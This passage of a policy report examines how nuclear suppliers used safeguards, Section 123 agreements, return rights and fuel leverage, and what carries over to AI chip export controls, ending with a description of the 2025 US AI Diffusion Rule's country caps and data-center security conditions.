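West Germany was Brazil's largest supplier. In 1975 the two governments agreed on eight power reactors and plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. Gall (1976) judged that the programme would meet Brazil's projected demand for nuclear power through 1990 and provide much of the technology for a bomb, if Brazil wanted one. Brazil accepted IAEA safeguards on everything it received. The United States objected that Brazil could copy the technology in a secret military plant (Krause 2005, *German Nuclear Export Policy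 and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*).

The United States had its own leverage, because it had sold Brazil the Angra I reactor and guaranteed its fuel. The Carter administration cancelled the guarantee, which revived demands in Brazil for an independent programme, *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra, 2018) reports. The army, navy and air force each started a secret one. The army planned a reactor suited to making plutonium, the air force tried to enrich uranium with lasers, and the navy succeeded in enriching it with centrifuges. A Brazilian government document from 1984 lists nuclear explosives, described as peaceful, among the objectives. Goldemberg and colleagues nevertheless found no historical evidence that either Brazil or Argentina had a programme to produce weapons.

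Krause argues that later events justified American fears of a secret Brazilian programme based on German technology. The technical record only partly supports him. Brazil did run a secret programme, but it abandoned the jet-nozzle enrichment method that Germany supplied, and its navy succeeded with centrifuges instead. The loss of American fuel may have contributed to the programme at least as much as German exports did.

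Argentina also managed without willing suppliers, though at greater expense. Carasales (1995), an Argentine ambassador, writes in his first-hand account, *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, that Argentina and Brazil both got around American restrictions by finding other suppliers or making the restricted items themselves.

Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved for reasons that had little to do with nuclear trade. In 1979 they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River, and in 1982 Brazil quietly helped Argentina during its war with Britain over the Falkland Islands. Civilian presidents took office in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. In November 1985 the two presidents declared that their nuclear programmes were peaceful, and over the next three years they visited each other's enrichment plants. Their declarations avoided the words "inspection" and "control"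 until 1989.

The next pair of presidents, Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil, made the decisive commitments. On 28 November 1990 they agreed to a common system of accounting for nuclear material, a joint agency to run it and negotiations with the IAEA. In July 1991 they signed a treaty that renounced nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. On 13 December 1991 the two governments, the joint agency and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which placed all nuclear material in both countries under safeguards. It entered into force in March 1994. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

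*"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), a history based on archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany, explains why Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency, ABACC, to inspect their nuclear plants. Negotiators first planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants. They came to fear that any suspicious finding would cause a dispute between the two governments, so they created an independent body. ABACC also stood between the two countries and the IAEA, whose inspectors Brazilians suspected might carry out industrial espionage. A Brazilian expert compared the agency to cotton wool between two crystals, which gives the history its title. IAEA officials at first doubted that ABACC could do technical work, and it took three years to convince them. AI developers who refuse a foreign government's inspectors to protect their secrets might find a joint agency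 easier to accept.

Carasales says that outside pressure played a part but "was not a deciding factor". As an Argentine diplomat, he had some reason to present the outcome as his country's own choice. But he also says that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's stronger guidelines and a shortage of money made it harder to turn to other suppliers, and that the foreign ministries, which led the talks, had become more aware of the political and technical disadvantages of refusing outside control. For Brazil, those disadvantages extended beyond nuclear goods. According to Goldemberg and colleagues, the US Commerce Department blocked sales of high-speed computers to Brazil's state oil company, its space institute and its universities.

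### West Germany changes its terms

West Germany's decision to require full-scope safeguards is the supplier action closest in time to the 1990 agreement between Argentina and Brazil. West Germany, Belgium and Switzerland had opposed such a requirement at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1985 review conference. At the next conference, held in Geneva from 20 August to 15 September 1990, West Germany argued for one (Risse 1991, *Nichtverbreitungsvertrag*, a German conference report).

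According to a British Foreign Office file, Nonproarchive's *Page 37 from FCO 177-779* (2023), a West German official told the British that his government would probably announce that it would supply listed nuclear materials only to countries that had accepted full-scope safeguards, with limited exceptions for existing contracts and items needed for nuclear safety. He expected little practical effect, because West Germany already demanded strict safeguards. The suppliers' 1992 rule contained the same two exceptions.

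The members of the 1990 conference could not agree on nuclear testing, so they issued no final declaration that could include their committee's recommendation on full-scope safeguards. Risse lists Britain among the states that had opposed the West German position. However, a British minister told Parliament that Britain had long considered a full-scope condition desirable, according to UK Parliament's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

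Menem and Collor made their commitments about three months after the Geneva conference opened, so the West German decision could have influenced them. But the two countries had been opening their plants to each other since the 1980s, and an exception for existing contracts could have covered much of what Brazil still expected from the 1975 deal. Outside pressure better explains the form of the commitments than the decision to make them. Argentina and Brazil could have reassured each other through ABACC alone, but Carasales says that by 1990 officials in both countries had concluded that other governments would not be satisfied without verification tied to the wider non-proliferation system.

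### South Africa

South Africa wanted enriched uranium for a US-supplied research reactor and for the French-built power station at Koeberg. In the mid-1970s the United States stopped sending fuel for the research reactor. After the 1978 US law, it refused to license fuel for Koeberg unless South Africa accepted full-scope safeguards.

The cut-off did not prevent South Africa from building bombs. It mined its own uranium and had begun building a pilot enrichment plant before the American refusal. The plant produced fuel for the research reactor and highly enriched uranium for weapons. South Africa bought fuel for its Koeberg power station in Europe. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built six bombs and then dismantled them. IAEA inspectors worked in South Africa throughout this period, but they had no right to enter the enrichment plant.

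In 1987 de Klerk's predecessor, P. W. Botha, implied that South Africa might soon join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Three years later Zimbabwe's delegate complained that nothing had come of it, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Twenty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1990). South Africa joined on 10 July 1991.

By then South Africa's reasons for having the bomb had weakened. Foreign troops were leaving Angola, Namibia had become independent, and de Klerk had begun to negotiate an end to apartheid. Goldemberg and colleagues add that the white leadership did not want to pass nuclear weapons on to a black government. Joining the treaty promised access to nuclear trade, but South Africa was also trying to escape much broader economic sanctions. The fuel cut-off had not produced this result in more than a decade, so it can't have been the main cause.

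### India, Pakistan and Israel

India, Pakistan and Israel never accepted full-scope safeguards, which would have required much more of them than of Italy or Japan. The treaty recognises only states that exploded a device before 1967 as nuclear powers, so India could join only by giving up the capability it had shown in 1974. Italy and Japan had no weapons to give up and already had most of their civilian plants under inspection.

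After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada stopped supplying its nuclear program, leaving a power reactor in Rajasthan unfinished. Indian engineers completed it and went on to build more reactors of the same type. The United States later held up fuel for the Tarapur reactors, and India found other sellers. Supply conditions made India's nuclear industry smaller and slower to develop, but they also made it less dependent on foreign help.

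Pakistan lost Canadian fuel and spare parts for its Karachi reactor in 1976 and learned to make its own fuel. It enriched uranium for bombs using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan stole from a plant run by a British, Dutch and German consortium at Almelo in the Netherlands. According to Krause, the plant had poor safeguards in its early years. Conditions on licensed exports could not prevent that theft. Pakistan also said repeatedly that it would accept full-scope safeguards if India did. Its refusal therefore depended partly on India's, whereas Argentina and Brazil were able to accept safeguards together.

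In 1974 Israel could have bought American power reactors with safeguards on those reactors alone. When Washington extended the requirement to all Israeli facilities, Israel backed away. O'Mahoney suggests that it may have wanted to keep inspectors out of the Dimona reactor, which it had used in its weapons programme. Israel has never built a nuclear power station.

Goldemberg and colleagues conclude from these refusals that denying technology can't ultimately stop a state determined to have the bomb, but can slow its programme until its politics change. That fits Brazil better than South Africa, which finished its bombs before its politics changed.

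### Why sanctions look less effective than threats

The best-known statistical study of nuclear trade appears to contradict the Italian and South Korean histories. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) analysed nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. According to O'Mahoney's summary, treaty members were on average no more likely than non-members to receive peaceful nuclear technology, and by one measure they were less likely to sign a cooperation agreement with a supplier.

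Part of the explanation is that suppliers often sold to non-members. West Germany sold to Brazil, and the United States at first offered reactors to Egypt and Israel without asking for full-scope safeguards. But the comparison could also miss conditions that worked. If a state joins because it fears losing its supply, its supply continues and the trade data show no improvement after it joins. The states that stay out tend to be those with another seller or little need for one.

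Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) examines the same difficulty in sanctions, covering countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000. Miller found that American sanctions seldom stopped a weapons programme already under way. But after US law made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, states that depended heavily on the United States for trade and security were less likely to start a programme. The sanctions the United States imposed fell mostly on governments with the least to lose.

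An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose thirty states are outside a treaty, and twenty of them depend on imported fuel. Suppliers announce that they will cut off any state that stays out. Eighteen of the dependent states join in time. The suppliers cut off the other twelve, and one later joins.

Anyone who counts sanctions sees one success in twelve, or 8 percent. But nineteen of the thirty states joined after the threat, or 63 percent. The second figure is too high if some of them would have joined anyway. If *w* is the number of those, the share of states that the threat changed is

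(19 − *w*) / 30.

If ten of the nineteen were already on their way in, the threat made the difference for nine states, or 30 percent. The sanctions data don't show how many were. Estimating that number requires the kind of evidence O'Mahoney used, such as dated cabinet decisions and private explanations. West Germany and the Netherlands were already on their way to ratifying, and South Korea almost certainly wasn't.

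The South Korean dates also weaken one of Miller's examples, because he treated South Korea's ratification as a response to the American loan threat. They weaken his broader argument less, because American threats did help to end the weapons programme in 1976. Canada's supply condition affected the separate decision to ratify, and a statistical model that measures only dependence on the United States would miss that effect.

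Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu later found, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), that treaty members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the tendency of states with little interest in weapons to join. That suggests that bringing a reluctant state into the treaty has some value, although South Korea shows that the effect isn't immediate.

### When conditions worked

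The nine histories suggest that supply conditions worked when the buyer depended on imports, could not buy on easier terms elsewhere, and had no weapon to give up.

| State | Needed foreign supply for its plans | Could manage without the supplier | Had a weapon or tested device | Accepted full-scope safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Yes | No | No | 1975 |
| South Korea | Yes | No | No | 1975 |
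| Japan | Yes | No | No | 1976 |
| Argentina | Partly | Yes, at a cost | No | 1991 |
| Brazil | Partly | Yes, at a cost | No | 1991 |
| South Africa | Partly | Yes, at a cost | Yes, until it dismantled its bombs | 1991 |
| India | Partly | Yes, at a cost | Yes | Never |
| Pakistan | Partly | Yes, at a cost | Yes, by the late 1980s | Never |
| Israel | No | Yes | Yes | Never |

The three states that depended most on imports ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty within about two years of India's 1974 nuclear test. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa held out for another fifteen years and changed policy only when their governments were also changing. No state accepted full-scope safeguards while it still had nuclear weapons.

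The nine cases can't show which of the three conditions mattered most, because the conditions tended to occur together. Italy, Japan and South Korea were also American allies, so they had less need of a bomb and more to lose from a quarrel with Washington. Canada's role in South Korea is the best evidence that supply mattered separately, since Canada was not protecting South Korea and was offering only reactors.

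For AI chips, buyers without their own chipmakers are closest to Italy's position, as long as the few countries able to supply advanced chips set similar terms. China is closer to Brazil or India, since it can make some chips itself and refusing to sell it more would give it more reason to expand that production.

A supplier's leverage also lasts longer with reactor fuel than with chips. Most power reactors need fresh fuel every year or two, so a supplier of enriched uranium could regularly reopen the question of safeguards. A chip keeps working without further deliveries, so an exporter that wants a buyer to keep its promises after the sale would have to rely on the buyer's need for the next generation of chips, or on some means of controlling those already delivered.

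## US nuclear cooperation agreements and control after delivery

American companies can't export a reactor or its fuel until the buyer's government has signed an agreement that gives the United States rights over the goods after they arrive. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires this agreement, usually called a 123 agreement. Congress rewrote the section in March 1978, four years after India's nuclear test, and the conditions it set then still apply.

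An agreement does not authorise any shipment by itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must also license each export, and it checks many of the same conditions every time (Kerr and Nikitin 2026, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*). US law also requires the government to stop exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state that tests a nuclear device or materially violates its IAEA safeguards, though the president can waive this. US control after delivery therefore depends partly on rights under the agreement and partly on the power to refuse further shipments.

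### The nine conditions

Section 123, which appears in the U.S. Code under *The Public Health and Welfare*, lists nine conditions.

| What the agreement must contain | What it lets Washington do after delivery |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the supplied goods, and on plutonium made with them, for as long as the buyer has them | Insist on inspection even after the agreement has ended |
| IAEA safeguards on all the buyer's peaceful nuclear activities | Stop further supply if the buyer closes any of them to inspectors |
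| No use in explosives or for any other military purpose | Treat such use as a breach, even if it has nothing to do with bombs |
| A right of return | Demand the goods back, with any plutonium made from them, if the buyer explodes a device or ends its IAEA agreement |
| Retransfer consent | Veto a transfer to another country or an unauthorised person |
| Adequate physical security | Object to poor protection against theft |
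| Consent to enrichment and reprocessing | Veto either process for supplied fuel or fuel used in a supplied reactor |
| Approval of storage sites for plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Reject a site |
| The same conditions on plants that the buyer builds with transferred sensitive technology | Apply all these rights to a copy of an American plant |

The conditions on full-scope safeguards and return do not apply to the five recognised nuclear powers. The president can drop any of the nine conditions on national security grounds, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement. An agreement that contains all nine takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto. None of the nine requires a buyer to give up enrichment or adopt the Additional Protocol.

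### The wording of one agreement

The United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United Arab Emirates on 21 May 2009. Its text, which the U.S. House of Representatives printed as *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), shows how negotiators turn the statute into obligations.

Under Article 5, the Emirates may not send American goods, or plutonium made with them, "beyond the recipient Party's territorial jurisdiction" unless both countries agree. The United States consented in advance only to shipments of spent fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing. Any plutonium recovered there can return to the Emirates only if the United States agrees again.

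Under Article 6, supplied material "shall not be reprocessed unless the Parties agree", and supplied uranium needs the same agreement before enrichment. The reprocessing veto also covers fuel from any other country if the Emirates use it in an American reactor. If the reactor is foreign and only some of the fuel is American, the American rights cover a proportional share of the plutonium:

share covered = plutonium produced × (American fuel used ÷ all fuel used).

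Suppose a reactor abroad burns 80 tonnes of fuel, 20 of them American, and produces 200 kilograms of plutonium. The United States has a veto over 50 kilograms. If it had also supplied the reactor, its veto would cover all 200.

American law also guides how Washington uses the veto. Before the government lets a state reprocess fuel in a plant that was not already reprocessing by March 1978, it must judge that this will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. It must give most weight to whether it would get "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the state could make a bomb. Consent can still be very broad. In 1988 Japan got 30 years of advance consent to send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing. According to Harvey's *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications*, only Japan and the Euratom states had advance consent before India obtained it in 2010. India's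 consent covers two new plants, which must operate under IAEA safeguards.

Fallback safeguards are in Article 10. If the IAEA stops applying safeguards for any reason, the two governments must immediately make arrangements that "provide assurance equivalent to that intended to be secured by the system they replace". An annex gives the United States three specific rights in the meantime:

- to review the design of supplied equipment and of any plant that handles the material;
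- to require records and reports;
- to send inspectors, who may visit any place necessary to account for the material, take measurements and install devices.

The Emirates must accept the individual inspectors but may not unreasonably reject them.

Article 17 extends these duties beyond the end of the agreement. They "shall continue in effect so long as any material, equipment or components" remain in the country, or until both governments agree that the goods are no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards.

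The right of return in Article 13 goes further than the statute requires. The United States can demand its goods back after a nuclear test or a material violation of the safeguards, retransfer or physical protection articles. It must consider whether the violation was deliberate and, if it was not, try to give the Emirates time to correct it. It must also pay fair market value for whatever it takes back.

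### Tarapur

In 1963, the United States and India signed an agreement for the Tarapur power station, near Bombay. International General Electric built two reactors there, which began operating in 1969 and ran on enriched uranium from the United States. The agreement was due to expire in October 1993. It required safeguards at Tarapur, but India could keep other nuclear plants closed to inspectors.

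The 1978 law made full-scope safeguards a condition of each export licence, so the requirement applied to existing customers as well as new ones. The United States could apply it to India without renegotiating the 1963 agreement or showing that India had breached it. India refused full-scope safeguards, and American fuel deliveries ended.

France then became the supplier. It sent uranium as a gas, and Business India (1993) describes how a plant in Hyderabad turned the gas into powder, pellets and finished fuel rods. In the station's early years, India had imported the rods ready-made from the United States. The magazine considers the change a major advance in India's ability to make its own fuel.

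The United States kept its claims when the uranium supplier changed. According to *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, by the Wisconsin Project, a group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, uranium for Tarapur was still being enriched under the US-India agreement in the mid-1980s. The group argued that American control came from the reactors as well as the fuel, so American conditions still applied to plutonium that an American reactor had produced from French uranium.

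France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and began to ask India for full-scope safeguards too. Sources conflict on when French supply ended. Business India reported in 1993 that France did not want to continue supplying fuel after its contract ended that October, but the India Environment Portal's *US lifts embargo* reports that India bought French fuel after the contract expired, under an interim safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Russia sent India fuel in 2001 under the safety exception.

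India and the United States disagreed for years about what India could do with the spent fuel. India maintained that after 1993 it could extract the plutonium and use it for any purpose, including weapons. In 1984 the Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* made the legal case that Washington could forbid the extraction, that US rights would not end in 1993, and that India was already in breach by announcing that they would.

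India and the United States had not resolved the disagreement when their 1963 agreement expired. In a 1993 news report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, a spokesman for India's Atomic Energy Commission said that the expiry automatically freed Tarapur from international safeguards and that the spent fuel was Indian property. An American official replied that the agreement allowed reprocessing only with American consent, which the United States had not given.

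Safeguards continued under the interim agreement with the IAEA. India still needed imported fuel, so it had a practical reason to accept them whatever the 1963 text meant. The United States had also weakened its own position, because India could point out that Washington had failed to deliver the fuel the agreement promised but still wanted India to honour the agreement's limits. The later Emirati wording, under which duties last as long as the goods do, leaves much less room for this kind of argument.

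### Whether the United States has ever demanded its goods back

The United States appears never to have exercised a right of return over nuclear goods. The most likely case would be India's Tarapur plant, but the India Environment Portal reports that Washington had neither removed the spent fuel nor conceded India's right to reprocess it. India's 1998 nuclear tests would be grounds for return under the 1978 conditions, but its agreement had expired five years earlier.

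Irradiated material would be very hard to take back. Fuel that has been in a reactor is so radioactive that workers must handle it under water or behind heavy shielding. It has to cool in a pool before it can travel, and then it needs shielded casks, a ship and a site in the United States that will accept it. By law, Congress reviews arrangements to store foreign spent fuel in the United States. The two governments would also have to agree on a fair market value for the fuel, which one may regard as a source of plutonium and the other as waste.

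Each of these steps requires help from the country giving up the fuel, and the right to demand the fuel back applies only after that country has broken its promises. The reactor is even harder to move, because its steel vessel is radioactive and removing it would mean closing a power station.

The Emirati agreement contains a milder version that may be more practical. In exceptional circumstances of proliferation concern, the United States can require the Emirates to send plutonium or enriched uranium to the United States or a third country. Washington could use this power before relations had broken down, although the spent fuel would be just as hard to move.

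### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Emirati agreement is best known for Article 7, under which the Emirates "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory". This rules out enrichment and reprocessing, even with technology from other countries or developed at home. The restriction does not bind other suppliers, such as France, an objection from critics that the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, reported in 2009. But the Emirates would breach its own promise by accepting a French enrichment plant, and the United States could then stop cooperation and demand its goods back.

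However, in March 2008, more than a year before signing, the Emirates had published a policy of renouncing both technologies. The agreement made an existing policy legally binding, so it is weak evidence that a supplier can persuade a reluctant buyer to renounce a technology.

A State Department spokesman later called the agreement "the gold standard", but in December 2013 the Obama administration announced that it would decide case by case whether to ask for renunciation. Vietnam's agreement the following year contains no renunciation, only a statement in its preamble that Vietnam intends to buy its fuel on international markets.

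Saudi Arabia refused the terms the UAE had accepted. Negotiations lasted more than a decade and stalled over American demands that the kingdom adopt the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing. Saudi Arabia also had other possible suppliers, having invited four companies, from Russia, China, France and South Korea, to bid for its first two power reactors, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The Trump administration dropped both demands, and the two countries' energy ministers signed an agreement in July 2026.

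Under the Saudi agreement, uranium "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after a two-year joint study. If this leads to a plant using American technology, enrichment would be limited to 5 percent uranium-235, enough for most power reactors. A further study could raise the limit to 20 percent, and going from there to weapons grade takes comparatively little additional work. The United States has never before transferred enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Press reports suggest that two confidential letters accompanying the agreement cover an American-run plant closed to Saudi staff and a ten-year wait before the kingdom could build its own.

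A separate US-Saudi safeguards agreement replaces the Additional Protocol. The IAEA would carry it out, and its board must approve it before any cooperation begins. The agreement covers only sites where US-Saudi cooperation takes place. Inspectors could enter these sites with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. The Arms Control Association doubts that inspectors could use the agreement to visit a suspected secret site, as the Additional Protocol would allow. Saudi Arabia has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the cooperation deal meets the full-scope condition in Section 123.

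It is less clear whether the US deal with Saudi Arabia fits the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 criteria for enrichment exports. Until a buyer has the Additional Protocol, the criteria allow "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA, including" a regional system. Washington could use the word "including" to argue that its arrangement with Saudi Arabia qualifies. The Arms Control Association treats the deal as a departure from the criteria and warns that other suppliers may follow.

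Opponents also worry that Saudi Arabia may seek nuclear weapons. Its crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, the kingdom would do the same as soon as possible, and the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) cites an American intelligence assessment from September 2026 that Riyadh had not ruled out nuclear weapons. Supporters answer that without a deal Saudi Arabia would turn to Russia or China, which would set fewer conditions. Neither country has yet supplied the kingdom with enrichment technology, and both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

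President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August for a review that lasts 90 days, not counting long adjournments. On 3 December AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that the agreement would enter into force later that month, but noted that the Democrats had won both chambers in November and that the next Congress could obstruct its implementation. Trump has insisted that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement does not require this, but his administration could in practice by withholding export licences.

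The Saudi terms could also affect the Emirates. In 2009 the United States promised the Emirates terms no less favourable than those it gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If Saudi Arabia gets an enrichment plant, the Emirates will have grounds to ask for release from Article 7.

### What would carry over to chips

Retransfer consent is the easiest nuclear control to apply to chips in law, because BIS already requires licences for re-exports and for transfers within a foreign country. Enforcing it would be harder, because a server full of AI chips fits in a van and is much easier to move unnoticed than a reactor. An agreement on the nuclear model would make the buyer's government keep an inventory and account for missing chips, as the Emirates must for uranium. It would also need to cover remote use, since customers in other countries can use a chip without moving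 it.

The US right to consent to enrichment and reprocessing suggests a similar veto over particular uses of chips, such as training a model above a certain size. The "timely warning" test would be hard to meet for such a veto. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 58 days to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and 50,000 would take under 12. Real runs take longer, but an inspector who came every three months could still miss one entirely. Meeting the test would require continuous monitoring, possibly by the chips themselves.

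The nuclear rules also cover what the supplied goods produce, which for chips would include trained models. The proportional formula can assign a quarter of a plutonium stock to the United States, but it fails for models because nobody can separate out the part that came from American chips. A chip agreement would have to cover the whole model once American chips had done some minimum share of the training. A buyer could avoid this by training sensitive models entirely on other chips. Any right over finished models would also be much weaker than a right over plutonium, because a buyer can hand over a model's weights and keep a copy.

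Fallback safeguards replace a main system, but no international agency inspects data centers, so American inspection would have to be the main system. The three rights in the US-Emirati agreement would apply well to data centers. The exporter could review a data center's design, require records of its use, and send inspectors whom the buyer had accepted. The US-Saudi safeguards agreement is a model for using an outside body instead, but that body, the IAEA, already had the staff and methods for the job.

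Chips lose their commercial value within a few years, but an old chip still runs as fast as it did when new, and better training methods may let it do more. A fixed expiry date for the duties would therefore be a mistake. The Emirati rule is better because duties end only when both governments agree that the goods no longer matter.

Chips would be physically much easier to take back than spent fuel because they are not radioactive and travel by ordinary freight. The fair market price of old chips would also be low. The exporter would still need the cooperation of a government that had just broken its promises, and the buyer could hide chips or keep using them while the two sides argued. Leasing might help. The Emirati agreement allows uranium to be leased as well as sold, and India's claim to the Tarapur fuel rested partly on owning it. If an American company owned the chips and ran the data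 center, it could shut them down without asking the buyer to return anything.

Washington could also cut off software updates, repairs and replacements, but this would work slowly because installed software keeps running. If 5 percent of a buyer's chips failed each year and it could replace none of them, 81 percent would still work after four years.

The Emirati agreement limits fuel deliveries to what the reactors need, which preserves US leverage by preventing the buyer from building up a large reserve. A chip exporter could likewise tie each shipment to a declared data center and hold back the next until inspectors had checked the last. In return, the United States promised to try to keep the Emirates reliably supplied with fuel. A chip buyer that knew what happened at Tarapur would want a similar promise, but a firmer promise would leave the exporter less able to threaten to withhold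 chips.

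## The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule covered chip sales to every country and is the broadest scheme of conditional chip supply so far. Unlike a 123 agreement, which binds the buyer's government, it put most of its conditions on the companies that would own the chips.

### The data-center program of 2024

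In 2023 the United States, which already required licenses to export advanced chips to China, extended the requirement to several other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. According to the Carnegie Endowment commentary *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), officials feared that Chinese institutions would rent the chips remotely or buy them through shell companies abroad. The Emirati company G42 got its chips only after months of negotiation, during which it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. At least one buyer was therefore willing to give up a rival supplier for American chips, but Washington couldn't negotiate like this over every data center.

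BIS tried to speed up approvals by extending its validated end user scheme, which had covered companies in China and India. Under the scheme, BIS checks a buyer in advance so that exporters can ship to it without a new licence for each order. In *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), BIS opened the scheme to data centers from 2 October 2024 and promised to review applicants against "detailed and verifiable criteria". Operators had to agree to on-site reviews, strict physical and network security, and new reporting requirements. BIS could also ask for assurances from the data center's host government.

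### Country groups and caps

The January 2025 rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and then relaxed this for some buyers. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three groups:

- The allied group was the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy without a licence once they had certified that they would not pass the chips on.
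- The barred group was Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS already presumed it would refuse them, and this did not change.
- The capped group was everyone else.

BIS chose the allies because they had safeguards against diversion and because it expected their companies to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Whether a country regulated the safety of AI models was not a criterion.

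The limits depended on which route a buyer took. The last column divides each limit by the H100's TPP of 15,832.

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer each year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per capped country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| The same, if the government gave assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| Approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
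| Approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

BIS would presume approval of licences until a country reached its cap and then refuse them. A government could get up to double the cap by committing to protect advanced chips in line with US national security interests. BIS would then add the country to a list in the regulation, and this list was empty on publication. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described such a government as aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. Assurances alone could not move a country into the allied group.

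By 2027 one approved company could hold more than six times as many chips in a country as that country's cap allowed. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), several companies could qualify in the same country, and their chips did not count towards its cap. The caps therefore mainly pressured buyers to seek approval. BIS set the company allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

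The rule offered two kinds of approval. National approval let a company from outside the barred group build in one named country, up to the limits in the table. Universal approval let a company from the allied group build anywhere outside the barred group, with no fixed number of chips. Instead it had to keep at least 75 percent of its computing power in the allied group and could put no more than 7 percent in any one other country. If *H* is the computing power it keeps in the allied group and *A* the amount elsewhere,

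A ≤ 0.25 × (H + A), so A ≤ H ÷ 3.

A company had to keep three chips in allied countries for each chip it placed in Malaysia or Brazil. An American company also had to keep half its total in the United States.

The rule was inconsistent about whether a national approval needed the host government's agreement. The supplement listing the conditions required an arrangement between the two governments. Another passage, in the copy of the regulation in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), provided only that Washington "may" seek assurances first.

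### The conditions for approved companies

BIS set out 19 numbered conditions. Number 12 covers eligibility and number 19 covers penalties. The table sorts the others.

| Condition | What the company had to do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Track record | Show a record of, or credible plan for, data-center security, obeying US export law and respecting human rights | Mostly diversion |
| 2. Military ties | Have no ties, including joint research, to military or military-intelligence users that BIS restricts | Diversion |
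| 3. Chinese suppliers | Stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from barred countries, and disclose joint ventures and shareholdings | Diversion |
| 4–5. Moving chips | Send none to barred countries or blacklisted parties; under universal approval, give 60 days' notice of moves between countries | Diversion |
| 6. Placement | Keep to the geographic shares (universal approval only) | Diversion, and keeping computing power in allied countries |
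| 7. Training | Train no model of 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more outside the allied group, or for a customer based outside it, without permission | Diversion, by limiting development |
| 8. Storing weights | Keep the weights of such models in allied countries, or in secure facilities abroad run by allied companies | Diversion |
| 9. Forbidden uses | Keep US-controlled goods out of weapons work, barred countries' militaries, censorship, unlawful surveillance and abusive genetic collection | Both |
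| 10–11. Reports and audits | Count chips by facility twice a year, keep records for five years, admit auditors and report any breach | Diversion, mainly |
| 13. Ownership | Be free of control or influence from barred countries | Diversion |
| 14–15. Security | Meet set standards for buildings, networks and model weights | Diversion |
| 16–17. Shipping and disposal | Track chips in transit, report losses within 30 days and dispose of old chips verifiably | Diversion |
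| 18. Staff | Vet everyone with unescorted access to the data center | Diversion |

The security standards required data centers to match FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The company also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and hardware and software to detect tampering.

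The rule denied unescorted access to staff who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a barred country, and required extra vetting for those who had worked for companies based there.

Condition 15 was meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights through its interfaces. A company had to determine the rate at which each interface needed to send out data and limit it to that rate. If that rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less, users could reach the model only through a narrow, thoroughly reviewed interface. For a model with one terabyte of weights, this stricter rule applied to any interface allowed to send about 63 kilobytes a second or more.

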